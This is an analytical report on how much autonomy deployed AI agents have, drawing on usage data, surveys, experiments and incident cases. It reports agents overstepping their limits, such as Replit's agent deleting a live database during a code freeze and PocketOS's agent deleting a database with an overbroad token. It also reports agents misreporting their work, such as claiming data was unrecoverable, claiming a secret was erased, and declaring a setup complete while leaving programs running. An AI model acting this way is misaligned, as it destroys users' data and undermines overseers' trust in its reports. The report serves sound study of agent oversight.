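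Users of Anthropic's apps can set each type of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". For example, someone might let Claude read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation. Organisations that use AI for higher-stakes work usually require approval just before a step that would be hard to reverse.

Since 2025, the American bank BNY has given some of its agents their own logins and human managers, and it calls them digital employees. One type searches the bank's software for security weaknesses and writes repairs, which a manager must approve. Another validates payment instructions. BNY restricts each agent to the systems of a particular team. A wrong repair or payment could be expensive, so the work meets at least the lenient threshold for stakes. But the need for approval means the repairs are not autonomous, and dividing the agents into types makes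 each one less general than its underlying model.

In hospitals, clinicians usually approve an AI tool's work by signing it. Epic, the largest supplier of electronic records to American hospitals, released AI Charting in early 2026. The tool listens to a consultation, drafts the clinical note and prepares orders for tests or drugs. A wrong drug order could kill a patient, but no order takes effect until the clinician signs it. The tool has some breadth within medicine because it must handle almost any complaint a patient might mention, but it can only write notes and prepare orders.

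The highest stakes are in war. The American armed forces use Palantir's Maven Smart System to combine intelligence and plan strikes. During the campaign against Iran in early 2026, the system included Anthropic's Claude, and the *Washington Post* reported that it suggested hundreds of targets and ranked them by importance. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said in March that AI tools had reduced some processes from hours or days to seconds, and that people would always make the final decisions about what to shoot and when. An error could easily meet the strict threshold for stakes, but by his account the system does not act alone, because a person must approve a strike after the software proposes a target.

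### Do people really check?

An approval step protects against errors only if the person approving would notice them. Anthropic writes that when a task takes dozens of actions, repeated requests for permission become a source of friction and "users sometimes tune them out". It gives no figures, but a company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own products.

To reduce careless approvals, Claude Code has a Plan Mode, in which the agent presents a plan and the user approves or edits the whole of it before work starts. Users probably make better decisions when they review one plan than when they approve dozens of actions one by one. But a plan cannot cover everything an agent will find along the way, and users may stop watching once they have approved it. The work is even harder to follow when the agent hands parts of it to other agents that run in parallel.

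The best measurements of how well people catch AI errors come from medicine. In a 2025 experiment by Joshua Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors answered patients' messages in a simulated inbox with the help of AI drafts, four of which contained planted errors. On average, the doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors, and they sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited. The experiment was small, and some doctors may have taken less care than usual because no real patient was waiting for a reply. But they also worked without the interruptions and time pressure of a real clinic, which would make errors easier to catch.

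A wrong AI suggestion can mislead even a careful reviewer. In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, along with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct rating 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent. The radiologists were examining every image rather than clicking mindlessly, and the suggestion influenced what they concluded from it. Asking people to slow down would not fully solve this, although asking them for their own rating before they see the AI's might help.

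Clinicians can get into the habit of ignoring hospital software that warns about drug interactions. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that they overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts. Many of the alerts were irrelevant, so clinicians were often right to ignore them, but people learn this way to ignore later ones too. An accurate agent creates the same problem. If 199 of its 200 drafts are fine, a reviewer who reads each one closely will usually find nothing to correct.

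Some lawyers don't check AI output before filing it, even though a court can punish them personally for what they file. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a lawsuit over an attack in an Alabama prison, a lawyer at the firm Butler Snow added citations from ChatGPT to two motions without verifying them. The colleague who had drafted the motions filed them without checking the additions. The cited cases did not exist or did not support the argument. The opposing lawyers noticed, and in July 2025 the judge disqualified three of the firm's lawyers from the case. ChatGPT was not acting as an agent, but the lawyers' review would have been no better if an agent had prepared the motions.

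Evidence about military decisions is scarcer, and governments dispute some of it. *+972 Magazine* reported in 2024 that Israeli officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person flagged by Lavender, a program that identified suspected militants in Gaza, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military rejected this account and said that analysts verified targets independently. In Iran, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That pace alone does not prove hasty review, because many people worked in parallel and planners had probably chosen many of the targets before the campaign began.

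By contrast, the doctors who reviewed Doctronic's recommendations in Utah's refill pilot disagreed with some of them, so they were clearly doing more than signing. But they knew that the state was watching and that their answers would decide whether the software could continue without them. Doctors in ordinary clinics seldom have either incentive. An employer could test its own reviewers by planting errors among the drafts, much as the Claude Code plugin plants defects to check whether the tests catch them.

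A hospital whose doctors sign the software's drug orders without reading them has lost much of the protection that review provides, but it has not authorised the software to act alone. Its deployment still narrowly fails the autonomy condition. But a manager who sets a quota that leaves four seconds for each approval, knowing that nobody can read the drafts in that time, has in effect allowed unsupervised use, whatever the written policy requires.

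Even without the approvals, most of these systems would be narrow. AI Charting would prescribe and order tests on its own, and BNY's payment agent would still handle only payments. They would be more like a driverless taxi than a general worker. The agents that come closest to combining autonomy, high stakes and generality are broad office assistants such as Claude Cowork, when users connect them to important accounts. The only remaining safeguard on an action such an assistant can already take may be a single setting, which the user can change from "needs approval" to "always allow".

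## What do usage data and surveys show about autonomy and risk together?

Individual cases show that people can let a general-purpose agent act alone by changing a setting, but not how often they do so or for what kind of work. The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, because agents built on its models send their requests through its servers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) estimated both the risk and the autonomy of nearly a million actions. Most other evidence comes from asking developers and executives about their agents.

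### Nearly a million actions

Many companies build their own agents on Claude through Anthropic's public API, which lets their software send requests to the model. These agents act by making tool calls, which might run code, search a database or send a message. The researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls.

Claude rated each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, using context that included the developer's instructions and the conversation so far. A risk score of 1 meant that an error would have no consequences, and 10 meant that it could cause substantial harm. Autonomy scores were low when the agent appeared to follow explicit human instructions and high when it appeared to work independently. The researchers set no strict criteria for each level, so the scores are more useful for comparing actions than for judging any one of them. They then clustered similar actions and averaged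 the scores within each cluster.

Most actions were low-risk. About 80 per cent of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of calls, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, and no other field made up more than a few per cent.

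In Anthropic's plot of the clusters by average score, the region of high risk and high autonomy was "sparsely populated but not empty". The table lists some clusters Anthropic gives as examples of high risk or high autonomy.

| What the agents did | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Planted hidden code to steal API keys (passwords for software), disguised as normal development | 6.0 | 8.0 |
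| Moved containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieved patients' medical records for users | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Responded to fire emergencies and gave safety information | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| Released bug fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Traded cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Watched email and alerted staff to urgent messages | 1.7 | 7.5 |
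| Monitored whether computer systems were working | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Only the first of these clusters scores high on both measures, and it is weak evidence of a dangerous deployment. Anthropic believes many of the apparent data thefts were security tests, and it could not tell whether the cryptocurrency trades involved real money. The clusters involving chemicals and medical records look more like real work with serious consequences, but the agents in them mostly followed instructions.

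### What the averages can hide

The cryptocurrency trades could include some very risky ones even though their average risk score is only 2.2. The average would be the same if one trade in 20 scored 9 and the rest averaged about 1.8. A $5 trade and a $5 million trade could belong to the same cluster, which the chart shows as a single point near the bottom of the risk scale.

Counting single calls instead of whole jobs has a similar effect. Suppose that in each job an agent makes 124 harmless calls to read invoices, match them to orders and look up bank details, and then sends one payment. Only 0.8 per cent of its calls are irreversible, but every job includes an irreversible step. In the real traffic, the share of jobs with such a step is probably much lower, since so much of the traffic is programming, but nobody can calculate it from these data because Anthropic has no reliable way to link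 separate API requests into jobs. For the same reason, Anthropic cannot tell whether one agent did several kinds of work, so the study does not measure generality.

In the sample, 0.8 per cent amounts to about 8,000 calls. Many were probably trivial, because the researchers counted sending an email to a customer as irreversible. The study does not report how many of the calls could have caused a large loss, or how many of those took effect without approval.

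The 73 per cent figure for human involvement could be too high or too low. It could be too high because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none, although the researchers' hand checks showed that it was nearly always right when it found no human involvement. It could be too low because a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, in software that Anthropic cannot see. And a person who is involved "in some way" has not necessarily approved the action before it took effect.

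To protect privacy, Anthropic also excluded clusters with too few customers or too few distinct calls, so if a single bank had let an agent move large sums without approval, the chart would probably not show it. This is a serious gap in the evidence on whether any such deployment exists, because the first ones are likely to be rare. The study is good evidence that risky, unsupervised actions made up a small share of Claude's traffic in early 2026, but it cannot show that there were none.

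The data also cover only one provider. OpenAI and Google do not appear to have published comparable scores for their customers' agents. *AI Agent Autonomy*, from a software vendor's research blog, jellyfishresearch, examines how long coding agents work and how people supervise them, but neither measures the harm an error could do.

### How Claude Code's users supervise it

Anthropic could follow whole sessions in its own product, Claude Code. Its default settings at the time required users to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions switched on full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent.

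Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.) Anthropic infers that, as people gain experience, they stop approving every step and instead watch for problems. This is plausible, though experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Either way, interruptions are a poor substitute for approval when an action, such as a payment, is irreversible.

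People were also less often involved in complex tasks. On the public API, 87 per cent of calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent of calls for highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler.

Claude Code partly made up for this by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, it stopped for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops). Only 11 per cent of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Such questions help when the model detects its own uncertainty, but they do not prevent mistakes it makes with confidence.

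The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turns grew quickly. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and new users gave the agent smaller jobs.

### Could agents handle more autonomy than they get?

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The company offers three kinds of evidence. First, the longest turns lengthened smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that people's trust and habits were limiting the agents. Second, among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Third,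 METR, an evaluation group, estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50 per cent chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

The METR comparison is the weakest of the three, as Anthropic largely acknowledges. METR's figure measures how long a task would take a person, while turn length measures how long the agent ran, and an agent may finish five hours of human work in 40 minutes. A 50 per cent success rate would also be far too low for unsupervised payments. The staff data are more relevant, but the models improved over the same months, which could explain both the higher success rate and the fewer interventions.

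The overhang is probably real in programming, where tests and version control make errors easy to catch and undo. It is much less certain in law, medicine or finance. Anthropic itself notes that checking an agent's work in these fields may take significant effort, which could make trust grow more slowly. A hospital might withhold permission from an accurate agent because it has no quick way to verify the agent's accuracy.

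Claude Code's approval step was giving little protection by the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of the permission requests they saw. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses the requests. Nearly half of command-line users had written rules that let the agent run certain commands without asking, and many of these rules were so broad that they allowed practically anything.

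A high approval rate could mean that most commands were safe. To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding exercise and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The testers were not working on their own code and had less to lose than real users, so the result may exaggerate the problem. But users seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. They rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests.

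On 14 August, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a separate program checks each action and blocks those that appear irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's systems. In October, the company announced the same default for most Claude apps on these plans. Organisations on enterprise plans could still decide at first whether to adopt it.

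The February figures probably understate how much agents now do alone, because actions that pass this check need no human approval. The effect on high-stakes work is harder to judge, because the check is designed to block actions that could do lasting damage. In Anthropic's tests it blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business runs on.

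In May and June 2026, Anthropic examined sessions that its safety software had flagged and used a model to grade the harm in each from 0 to 10. A score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Harmful actions that scored 7 or higher and that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of sessions in auto mode.

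These percentages would be far lower across all sessions, because the software had picked out suspicious ones. The two groups of users may also have done different work, so the comparison does not prove that auto mode is safer. It shows that a coding agent can cause serious losses with or without an approval step. But users had not clearly asked for these actions, so the data reveal little about what organisations knowingly allow.

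### How companies build their agents

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents, both conducted between April and November 2025. Its main results come from only the 86 survey responses that described systems in production or pilot use.

Of these deployed agents, 68 per cent ran for at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47 per cent ran for fewer than 5. Only 60 people answered this question, so even with a random sample the 68 per cent would be uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way. The sample was not random, because Pan and colleagues recruited respondents through conferences, an online course and professional networks.

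In 16 of the 20 cases covered by the interviews, developers kept control by fixing the sequence of tasks in advance. For example, an agent that helped clinicians get approval from insurers always looked up the patient's coverage, then reviewed whether the treatment was medically necessary, then identified risks. It worked alone within each task but could not change the overall plan. Another agent investigated software failures and wrote reports for engineers, but could not alter the live system. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent worked in a sandbox with strict automated tests.

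Agents under these restrictions also did important work. Finance and banking was among the most common fields in the survey, and 69 per cent of the agents retrieved confidential data. Developers made such work safer by limiting what the agent could do or by asking an expert to approve the result. Reliability was their main difficulty, partly because errors can take a long time to appear. A team whose agent handles insurance may learn of a mistake only when the company loses money or a patient's treatment is delayed.

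However, a low step count does not prove that someone approves the important step. An agent could send a payment in its second step and report to a person in its third. The count is also likely to be out of date, because the teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, and some agents have since worked for hours without stopping. Pan and colleagues advise against treating their figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

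Their explanation for the restrictions may remain valid longer than the numbers. The researchers suggest that human oversight could remain a deliberate part of the design even as models improve. That seems likely where nobody can check an agent's work automatically, but less likely in programming, where Claude Code's users already let it take many actions without approval.

### What executives report

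Surveys of executives cover more companies but usually reveal less about what the agents are allowed to do. *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's annual survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), reported in August 2026 that 40 per cent of respondents from large organisations were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. Respondents would be counted whether their agents drafted emails for approval or signed contracts on their own.

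Technology companies are setting more limits on agents' autonomy, according to an October survey by the consultancy KPMG. *Autonomous AI Forces a Key Enterprise Architecture Choice* (Blake, 2026) reports that the share of surveyed companies that had identified high-risk uses in which agents may not make decisions autonomously rose from 22 to 67 per cent in one quarter.

The technology edition of KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026) for the second quarter covered 100 American leaders at companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. If the October sample was about the same size, chance could explain only about 12 points of the 45-point rise. But other answers in this series also change abruptly. Between the first and second quarters, the share of technology leaders who said access to cheaper models influenced their strategy rose by 40 points, to 90 per cent. It is unlikely that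 so many large companies changed their strategies within three months. A different mix of respondents or a change in the question could produce such jumps.

The starting point of 22 per cent also looks low. In KPMG's first-quarter survey across industries, which had 237 respondents (KPMG, 2026), 43 per cent of businesses had already barred agents from acting autonomously in some high-risk uses, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Technology companies may have been more permissive than others, but the 22 per cent may also have been unusually low and the later rise partly a return to normal.

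Even if the whole rise is real, agents do not necessarily have less autonomy. A company with no agents near its payment system does not need a rule about them. Once it starts connecting agents to important systems, it has a reason to forbid some uses, and it may allow others at the same time. Blake reports that every technology company in the October survey had deployed agents.

"Human in the loop" can mean that a person validates an agent's outputs without overseeing every action or decision, as it did in KPMG's (2026) second-quarter survey across industries. In that survey, 52 per cent of respondents chose this model, making it the most popular way to reduce the risks from agents. An agent that emails 30 suppliers and then submits a summary for approval would fit this description, even though nobody saw the emails before they went out.

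The technology publication VentureBeat surveyed people at organisations that already deploy autonomous agents about a consequential step, letting agents change live software. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that 56 per cent of respondents in August let agents make some of these changes based on automated tests alone, or were preparing to do so within a year. In July it was 75 per cent. The share that already allowed such changes could be much smaller, and the figures do not apply to companies in general because every organisation surveyed already used autonomous agents.

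In December 2026, *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), by the accounting and consulting firm EY, reported that 41 per cent of organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions. EY and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 1,754 senior leaders in business and government, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026). Only 6 per cent said they could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them.

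Taken literally, this would mean that about 720 respondents worked at organisations whose agents had authority over important decisions. But a "material" decision could be anything from a discount for a large customer to the purchase of another company. An agent can also "make" a decision that a manager confirms before anyone acts on it. Senior leaders may not know which of these happens in their own organisation. Asking them for the largest sum an agent had committed in the past month without anyone's approval would be more informative.

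## Do any deployments meet all three conditions?

Individual deployments provide better evidence than surveys of executives, which cannot show whether any single agent is autonomous, general and trusted with high-stakes work. The deployments that seem most likely to meet all three conditions are especially useful.

Lassiter and Bent wrote in September 2026 that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. If they are right, no deployment meets the strict test. They took the claim from a 2025 paper by Jovanović and Campbell rather than examining products themselves, and that paper came out before personal agents such as OpenClaw became popular in early 2026. The claim also depends on what "fully autonomous" means. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* applies the term to agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits people have set in advance, and many coding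 agents come close to that when their users switch off approvals.

Staufer and colleagues found general-purpose products that can do much of their work without approval. Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, carries out a task without pausing for approval, and the user cannot easily intervene until it finishes. On six platforms for building business agents, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and Google Gemini Enterprise, a finished agent can start work without human involvement when an email arrives or a database changes. Four of the 30 products in the index had no documented way to stop them. But the index relies on public documents about products, so it cannot show whether any customer has connected such an agent to a payroll or a bank account.

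*The CAP Theorem for AI Agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that no agent can be autonomous, reliable and open-ended at the same time. It assumes that an agent has some chance of error, ε, on every task. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in n tasks is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows. An agent with an error rate of one in 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance of making at least one error in its first 1,000 tasks. The arithmetic is right, but it applies equally to human employees. People can also deploy an agent that will eventually fail, so the argument is a reason for caution rather than evidence that no such deployment exists.

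### Personal assistants

OpenClaw is probably the strongest candidate. Its owner installs it on a computer, links it to a language model and sends it instructions through a messaging app. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) explains that it can then use the computer's files, command line, web browser and applications. It also keeps a memory between conversations. If the owner is logged in to an email account, an online shop or a bank, the agent may be able to use those too. This range of tasks can meet even the strict threshold for generality.

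The agent can also start work without a new instruction. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes two ways this happens. By default, a "heartbeat" prompts the agent every 30 minutes to go through a checklist and deal with anything that needs attention, such as an unanswered email. Owners can also schedule jobs for particular times.

In May 2026, OpenClaw's default setting for a computer with one trusted owner let the agent run commands without asking, according to its security documentation. The developers say this is intentional, though they advise owners to start by giving the agent as little access as possible. Owners can turn approvals on but may not leave them on for long. OpenClaw writes in a post about its security plans that approval requests arrive faster than anyone can read them, and that after a few minutes users turn approvals off so that work can continue.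 The post gives no figures, but the high approval rate among Claude Code's users suggests a similar problem. For users of OpenAI's models, OpenClaw offers a reviewing agent in place of manual approval, so no human checks the action.

These defaults may have changed since. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) reports that version 2.0 revised the security features, automations and installation process. Easier installation probably attracts owners who know less about what they are permitting.

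The worst plausible loss depends on what the owner connects to the agent. If the agent can only reach a calendar, an error might cause a missed appointment. If it can reach the family's files and a cryptocurrency wallet, it could delete the only copy of important records or send savings to the wrong person. Nobody can reverse a cryptocurrency payment without the recipient's help.

Other agents have already caused losses like these. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) describes a user who asked Claude Cowork to clean up a desktop and lost a folder with about 15 years of family photographs. In another case, an attacker gained access to a trading agent's dashboard and gave the agent deceptive instructions, and about $106,200 in cryptocurrency left the wallet before anyone noticed.

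An OpenClaw owner can stop the agent, but not always in time. Summer Yue's agent had deleted more than 200 emails by the time she reached her computer and ended the program.

Yue had told the agent to wait for her approval, so she had not authorised the deletions. But an owner who understands the settings, connects important accounts and leaves approvals off has authorised a general agent to take high-stakes actions alone. Such a deployment meets the lenient thresholds for all three conditions. Nobody has counted these owners, but there are almost certainly some. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had 2.6 million registered agents within weeks of its launch. Even if a few people registered most of them, OpenClaw has many users.

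Larger companies are now entering the same market. OpenAI announced always-on agents called Dots in September 2026, according to ClawBeat's *The Battle to Be Your Personal AI Agent Is Here* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a *WIRED* story. Dots could make this kind of deployment much more common if OpenAI lets them spend money or delete files without approval.

### The Agents of Chaos experiment

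The strict threshold for autonomy requires an agent to be able to do a whole job alone, and an agent with permission to act alone may still be unable to do that. In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues set up six OpenClaw agents, each with its own virtual machine. The agents had email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and unrestricted use of the command line. Four ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to break them.

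The agents showed little initiative. They rarely used heartbeats or scheduled jobs unless their owners told them to, and they kept asking for detailed instructions even after being told to act autonomously. An instruction to check email and respond when appropriate took several days to refine because the agent at first kept replying to messages it had already answered. The researchers placed the agents at level 2 on an autonomy scale from 0 to 5. The agents could complete subtasks such as sending an email, but could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them and a person should take over.

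The agents also obeyed people they should not have. One researcher asked an agent she did not own to keep a password secret and then to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed a "nuclear" option, and with her approval it wiped its own email setup. It then reported that the secret was gone, but its owner found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

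Another researcher told an agent that he was running out of time to solve a technical problem, and it sent him a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. In a third test, the agent refused a direct request for an invented Social Security number in an email, but when asked for the whole email, it handed over everything, including the number and bank account details.

Some failures wasted resources without exposing any data. Two agents told to respond to each other's messages kept replying for about an hour. When a researcher asked an agent to monitor a file and keep it up to date, the agent started two background programs that had no instruction to stop, then reported that the setup was complete.

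The experiment does not show how often an ordinary owner would have such problems. The researchers were looking for failures, and the models they used are no longer the best available. They also ignored OpenClaw's advice not to let people who do not trust each other share one agent. But an agent that reads its owner's email receives messages from strangers in normal use, so following that advice would not remove the risk entirely.

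These agents do not count as a deployment that meets the three conditions, because they were set up for testing and the most sensitive data were fictional. They are relevant because many people run the same software on their own computers. If the agents on those computers also need frequent instructions, few of them reach the strict threshold for autonomy, whatever their owners allow them to do.

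### Shops run by agents

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests agents in real businesses, have put agents in charge of shops. In their first trial, in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had $1,000 and one month to run a small shop in Anthropic's office. It chose products, set prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work.

The shop lost money. Reeve and Behrens, in *A Pragmatic View Of AI Agents In The Enterprise*, describe how Claude sold speciality items below cost and gave a 25 per cent discount to Anthropic's employees, who made up 99 per cent of the shop's customers. When employees pointed out the problem, Claude agreed to end the discount but restored it within days. Wang and colleagues report that in a later three-week trial in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom, customers persuaded Claude to set prices to zero, give away stock and buy a live fish, and the business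 went broke.

Anthropic reported in December 2025 that its own shop, helped by newer models and better tools, had largely stopped losing money in a second phase of the project. These trials meet the lenient thresholds for autonomy and generality but not for stakes. The first shop could lose at most roughly the price of a laptop, and the people running the trial could end it at any time.

Andon Labs moved to a higher-stakes deployment in April 2026, when it opened a shop in San Francisco managed by an agent called Luna. Luna had a budget of about $100,000, chose the stock and hired staff. A bad hiring decision affects someone outside the company, although Andon Labs formally employed the staff and guaranteed their pay.

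Andon Labs's experiment is perhaps the clearest case of a company knowingly putting a fairly general agent in charge of consequential decisions. It is less clear that one plausible error could cause a serious loss. A bad stock order might waste a few thousand dollars, while a poorly drafted contract might cost much more. Andon Labs had accepted the risk of losing the $100,000 and could take back control, so it had far less at stake than a family that put the same amount into a shop.

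### Coding agents with access to live systems

Coding agents have caused some of the most serious documented losses, usually because they had access to a company's live systems as well as a copy of its code. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything, but it ran commands that deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives.

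The agent then wrote that it had acted "without permission" and told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. This was also wrong, and he recovered the records. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company started automatically separating customers' test databases from their live ones.

Separate databases address the cause better than a stricter instruction would. Wang and colleagues point out that a prohibition in a prompt is only a request, which the agent weighs against other requests. An agent without the password to the live database cannot delete the data, even if it misreads or disregards the user's instructions.

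A case from April 2026 shows how little time people may have to react. PocketOS, a small software company, was using an agent in the coding program Cursor for a routine task in a test environment. The agent used an access token for Railway, which hosted the company's data. Someone had issued the token for managing web domains, but it also allowed the holder to delete live data. In about nine seconds, the agent deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it. An engineer could in principle have stopped the agent, but nobody could have noticed, understood and acted so quickly.

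Large companies have similar problems. In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, assigned a bug to the company's coding agent, Kiro. The agent inherited the engineer's elevated access, which let it change live systems without the usual approval from two people. It deleted and recreated the environment, and a service in mainland China was unavailable for about 13 hours. Amazon blamed access settings that were broader than intended, rather than the AI.

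All three agents did varied work within software engineering, and their actions took effect without approval. The possible losses met at least the lenient threshold for stakes, and permanent data loss might have threatened the survival of a small company like PocketOS. But none of these deployments was authorised in the relevant sense. Lemkin had forbidden the changes, Amazon required a second person to approve such changes, and nobody at PocketOS had intended the agent to delete live data.

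Some organisations in VentureBeat's August survey do let agents change live software with no check beyond automated tests. If that software handles payments or patients' records, these deployments probably meet the lenient thresholds for all three conditions, and the agents are authorised to act this way. But the survey did not cover how much harm the permitted changes could do. A company might let its agent correct a spelling mistake on its website but not change the checkout.

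### Agent teams inside AI companies

AI companies' internal deployments may be the most autonomous, because the companies have early access to the best models and their staff know how to use them. Outsiders can learn little about these deployments beyond what the companies publish.

The companies themselves report that their agents work unattended for long periods, as with Codex's overnight tasks and the Bun rewrite. The worst plausible loss is large because these companies' systems hold customer data and model weights, the numbers a company gets from expensive training. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the company's safeguards.

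But in the same accounts, people make important decisions. Sumner, for example, decided when to merge Bun's new code and could stop the agents at any time. Anthropic said in May 2025 that access to its model weights required authorisation from two people. By these accounts, the agents have a great deal of freedom in work that people can undo, but much less where a mistake would be hard to reverse.

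In a discussion with Narayanan, Cotra suggested watching for signs of much broader trust in AI agents, such as agents that reach the level of team leads, handle procurement and move significant amounts of money. Narayanan, who expects AI to spread gradually, said such evidence would substantially change his views. An agent that managed staff, chose suppliers and paid them without approval would easily meet the lenient thresholds, and could meet the strict ones if the sums were large enough.

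Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts of these projects describe agents that write, test and review code, which is a narrower role. This is weak evidence that no company gives agents a broader one, because AI companies have more commercial reason to publicise agents that save months of work than an agent that can spend millions of dollars with nobody checking.

### Why incidents do not prove authorisation

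The largest collection of failures comes from Wang and colleagues, who analysed 695 incidents. They searched two public databases of AI incidents for cases in which an agent's interaction with people had gone wrong, and checked each case against news reports. They classed 453 cases, in which the user took part in each step, as low autonomy, while the agent took the lead in the other 242.

They sorted the failures into 12 types, such as exceeding the user's request or causing irreparable damage. All 12 occurred at both low and high autonomy. Failures at low autonomy were typically bad answers that a person could still reject, while those at high autonomy were more often actions that had already taken effect. In 60 incidents, people could see the problem but had no real chance to stop it, and 54 of those involved high autonomy.

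The 242 cases are not a count of agents that acted without approval, because the high-autonomy group also includes agents whose proposals a person approved. The study also defines agents broadly enough to include systems such as Tesla's Autopilot. The total is incomplete as well. When the researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 records that their search had passed over, 23 belonged in the study, which suggests that the databases contain about 230 more. They also warn that the counts reflect what became public, not how common each kind of failure is.

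An agent that causes damage must have had dangerous access, but people often grant access without deciding whether the agent is fit to use it alone. An agent may inherit an engineer's permissions, find a token that grants more access than anyone remembers, or run under a default setting that its owner never checked.

One case in the study shows how hard it can be to tell whether anyone made that decision. An agent that reconciled accounts for a financial firm received a request that looked like routine administration, and it exported 45,000 customer records. The export required no approval. The outcome would have been the same whether the firm had considered the risk and decided that the agent could handle exports alone, or nobody had thought about exports at all.

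Incident databases also miss the deployments that would provide the best evidence of authorisation. If a company's agent has paid suppliers without approval for a year and made no serious mistakes, there is no incident to report. The company's managers may have weighed the risks carefully, but outsiders would learn of the arrangement only if the company disclosed it.

### The candidates compared

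The table applies the thresholds to each kind of deployment.

| Candidate | Acts without approval | Worst plausible loss | Range of tasks | Authorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw with important accounts connected and approvals off | Yes, but it may often need instructions (lenient) | A household's savings or records (lenient, possibly strict) | Different kinds of work (strict) | Yes, if the owner understands the settings |
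| Anthropic's office shop | Yes, on prices and discounts (lenient) | About $1,000 (below lenient) | One small business (lenient) | Yes |
| Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco | Yes, including hiring (lenient) | Part of a $100,000 budget (borderline lenient) | One business with varied tasks (lenient) | Yes, as an experiment |
| Coding agents with access to live systems | Yes, in the documented failures (lenient) | A company's data (lenient, strict for some small firms) | Software engineering (lenient) | No at Replit, PocketOS and Amazon, but yes at some other companies |
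| Agent teams inside AI companies | Not at the most consequential steps, by the companies' accounts | Stolen model weights or customer data (strict) | Mostly software work (lenient) | Only for work before those steps |

Under the lenient thresholds, some deployments very probably meet all three conditions. Personal assistants with approvals off and important accounts connected meet them, and so do coding agents that companies allow to change important live software. The evidence for both is indirect, since it comes from default settings, developers' descriptions of their users and a survey, rather than from a named owner's public account. Andon Labs has publicly described its own deployment, but the stakes of running its shop are only borderline high.

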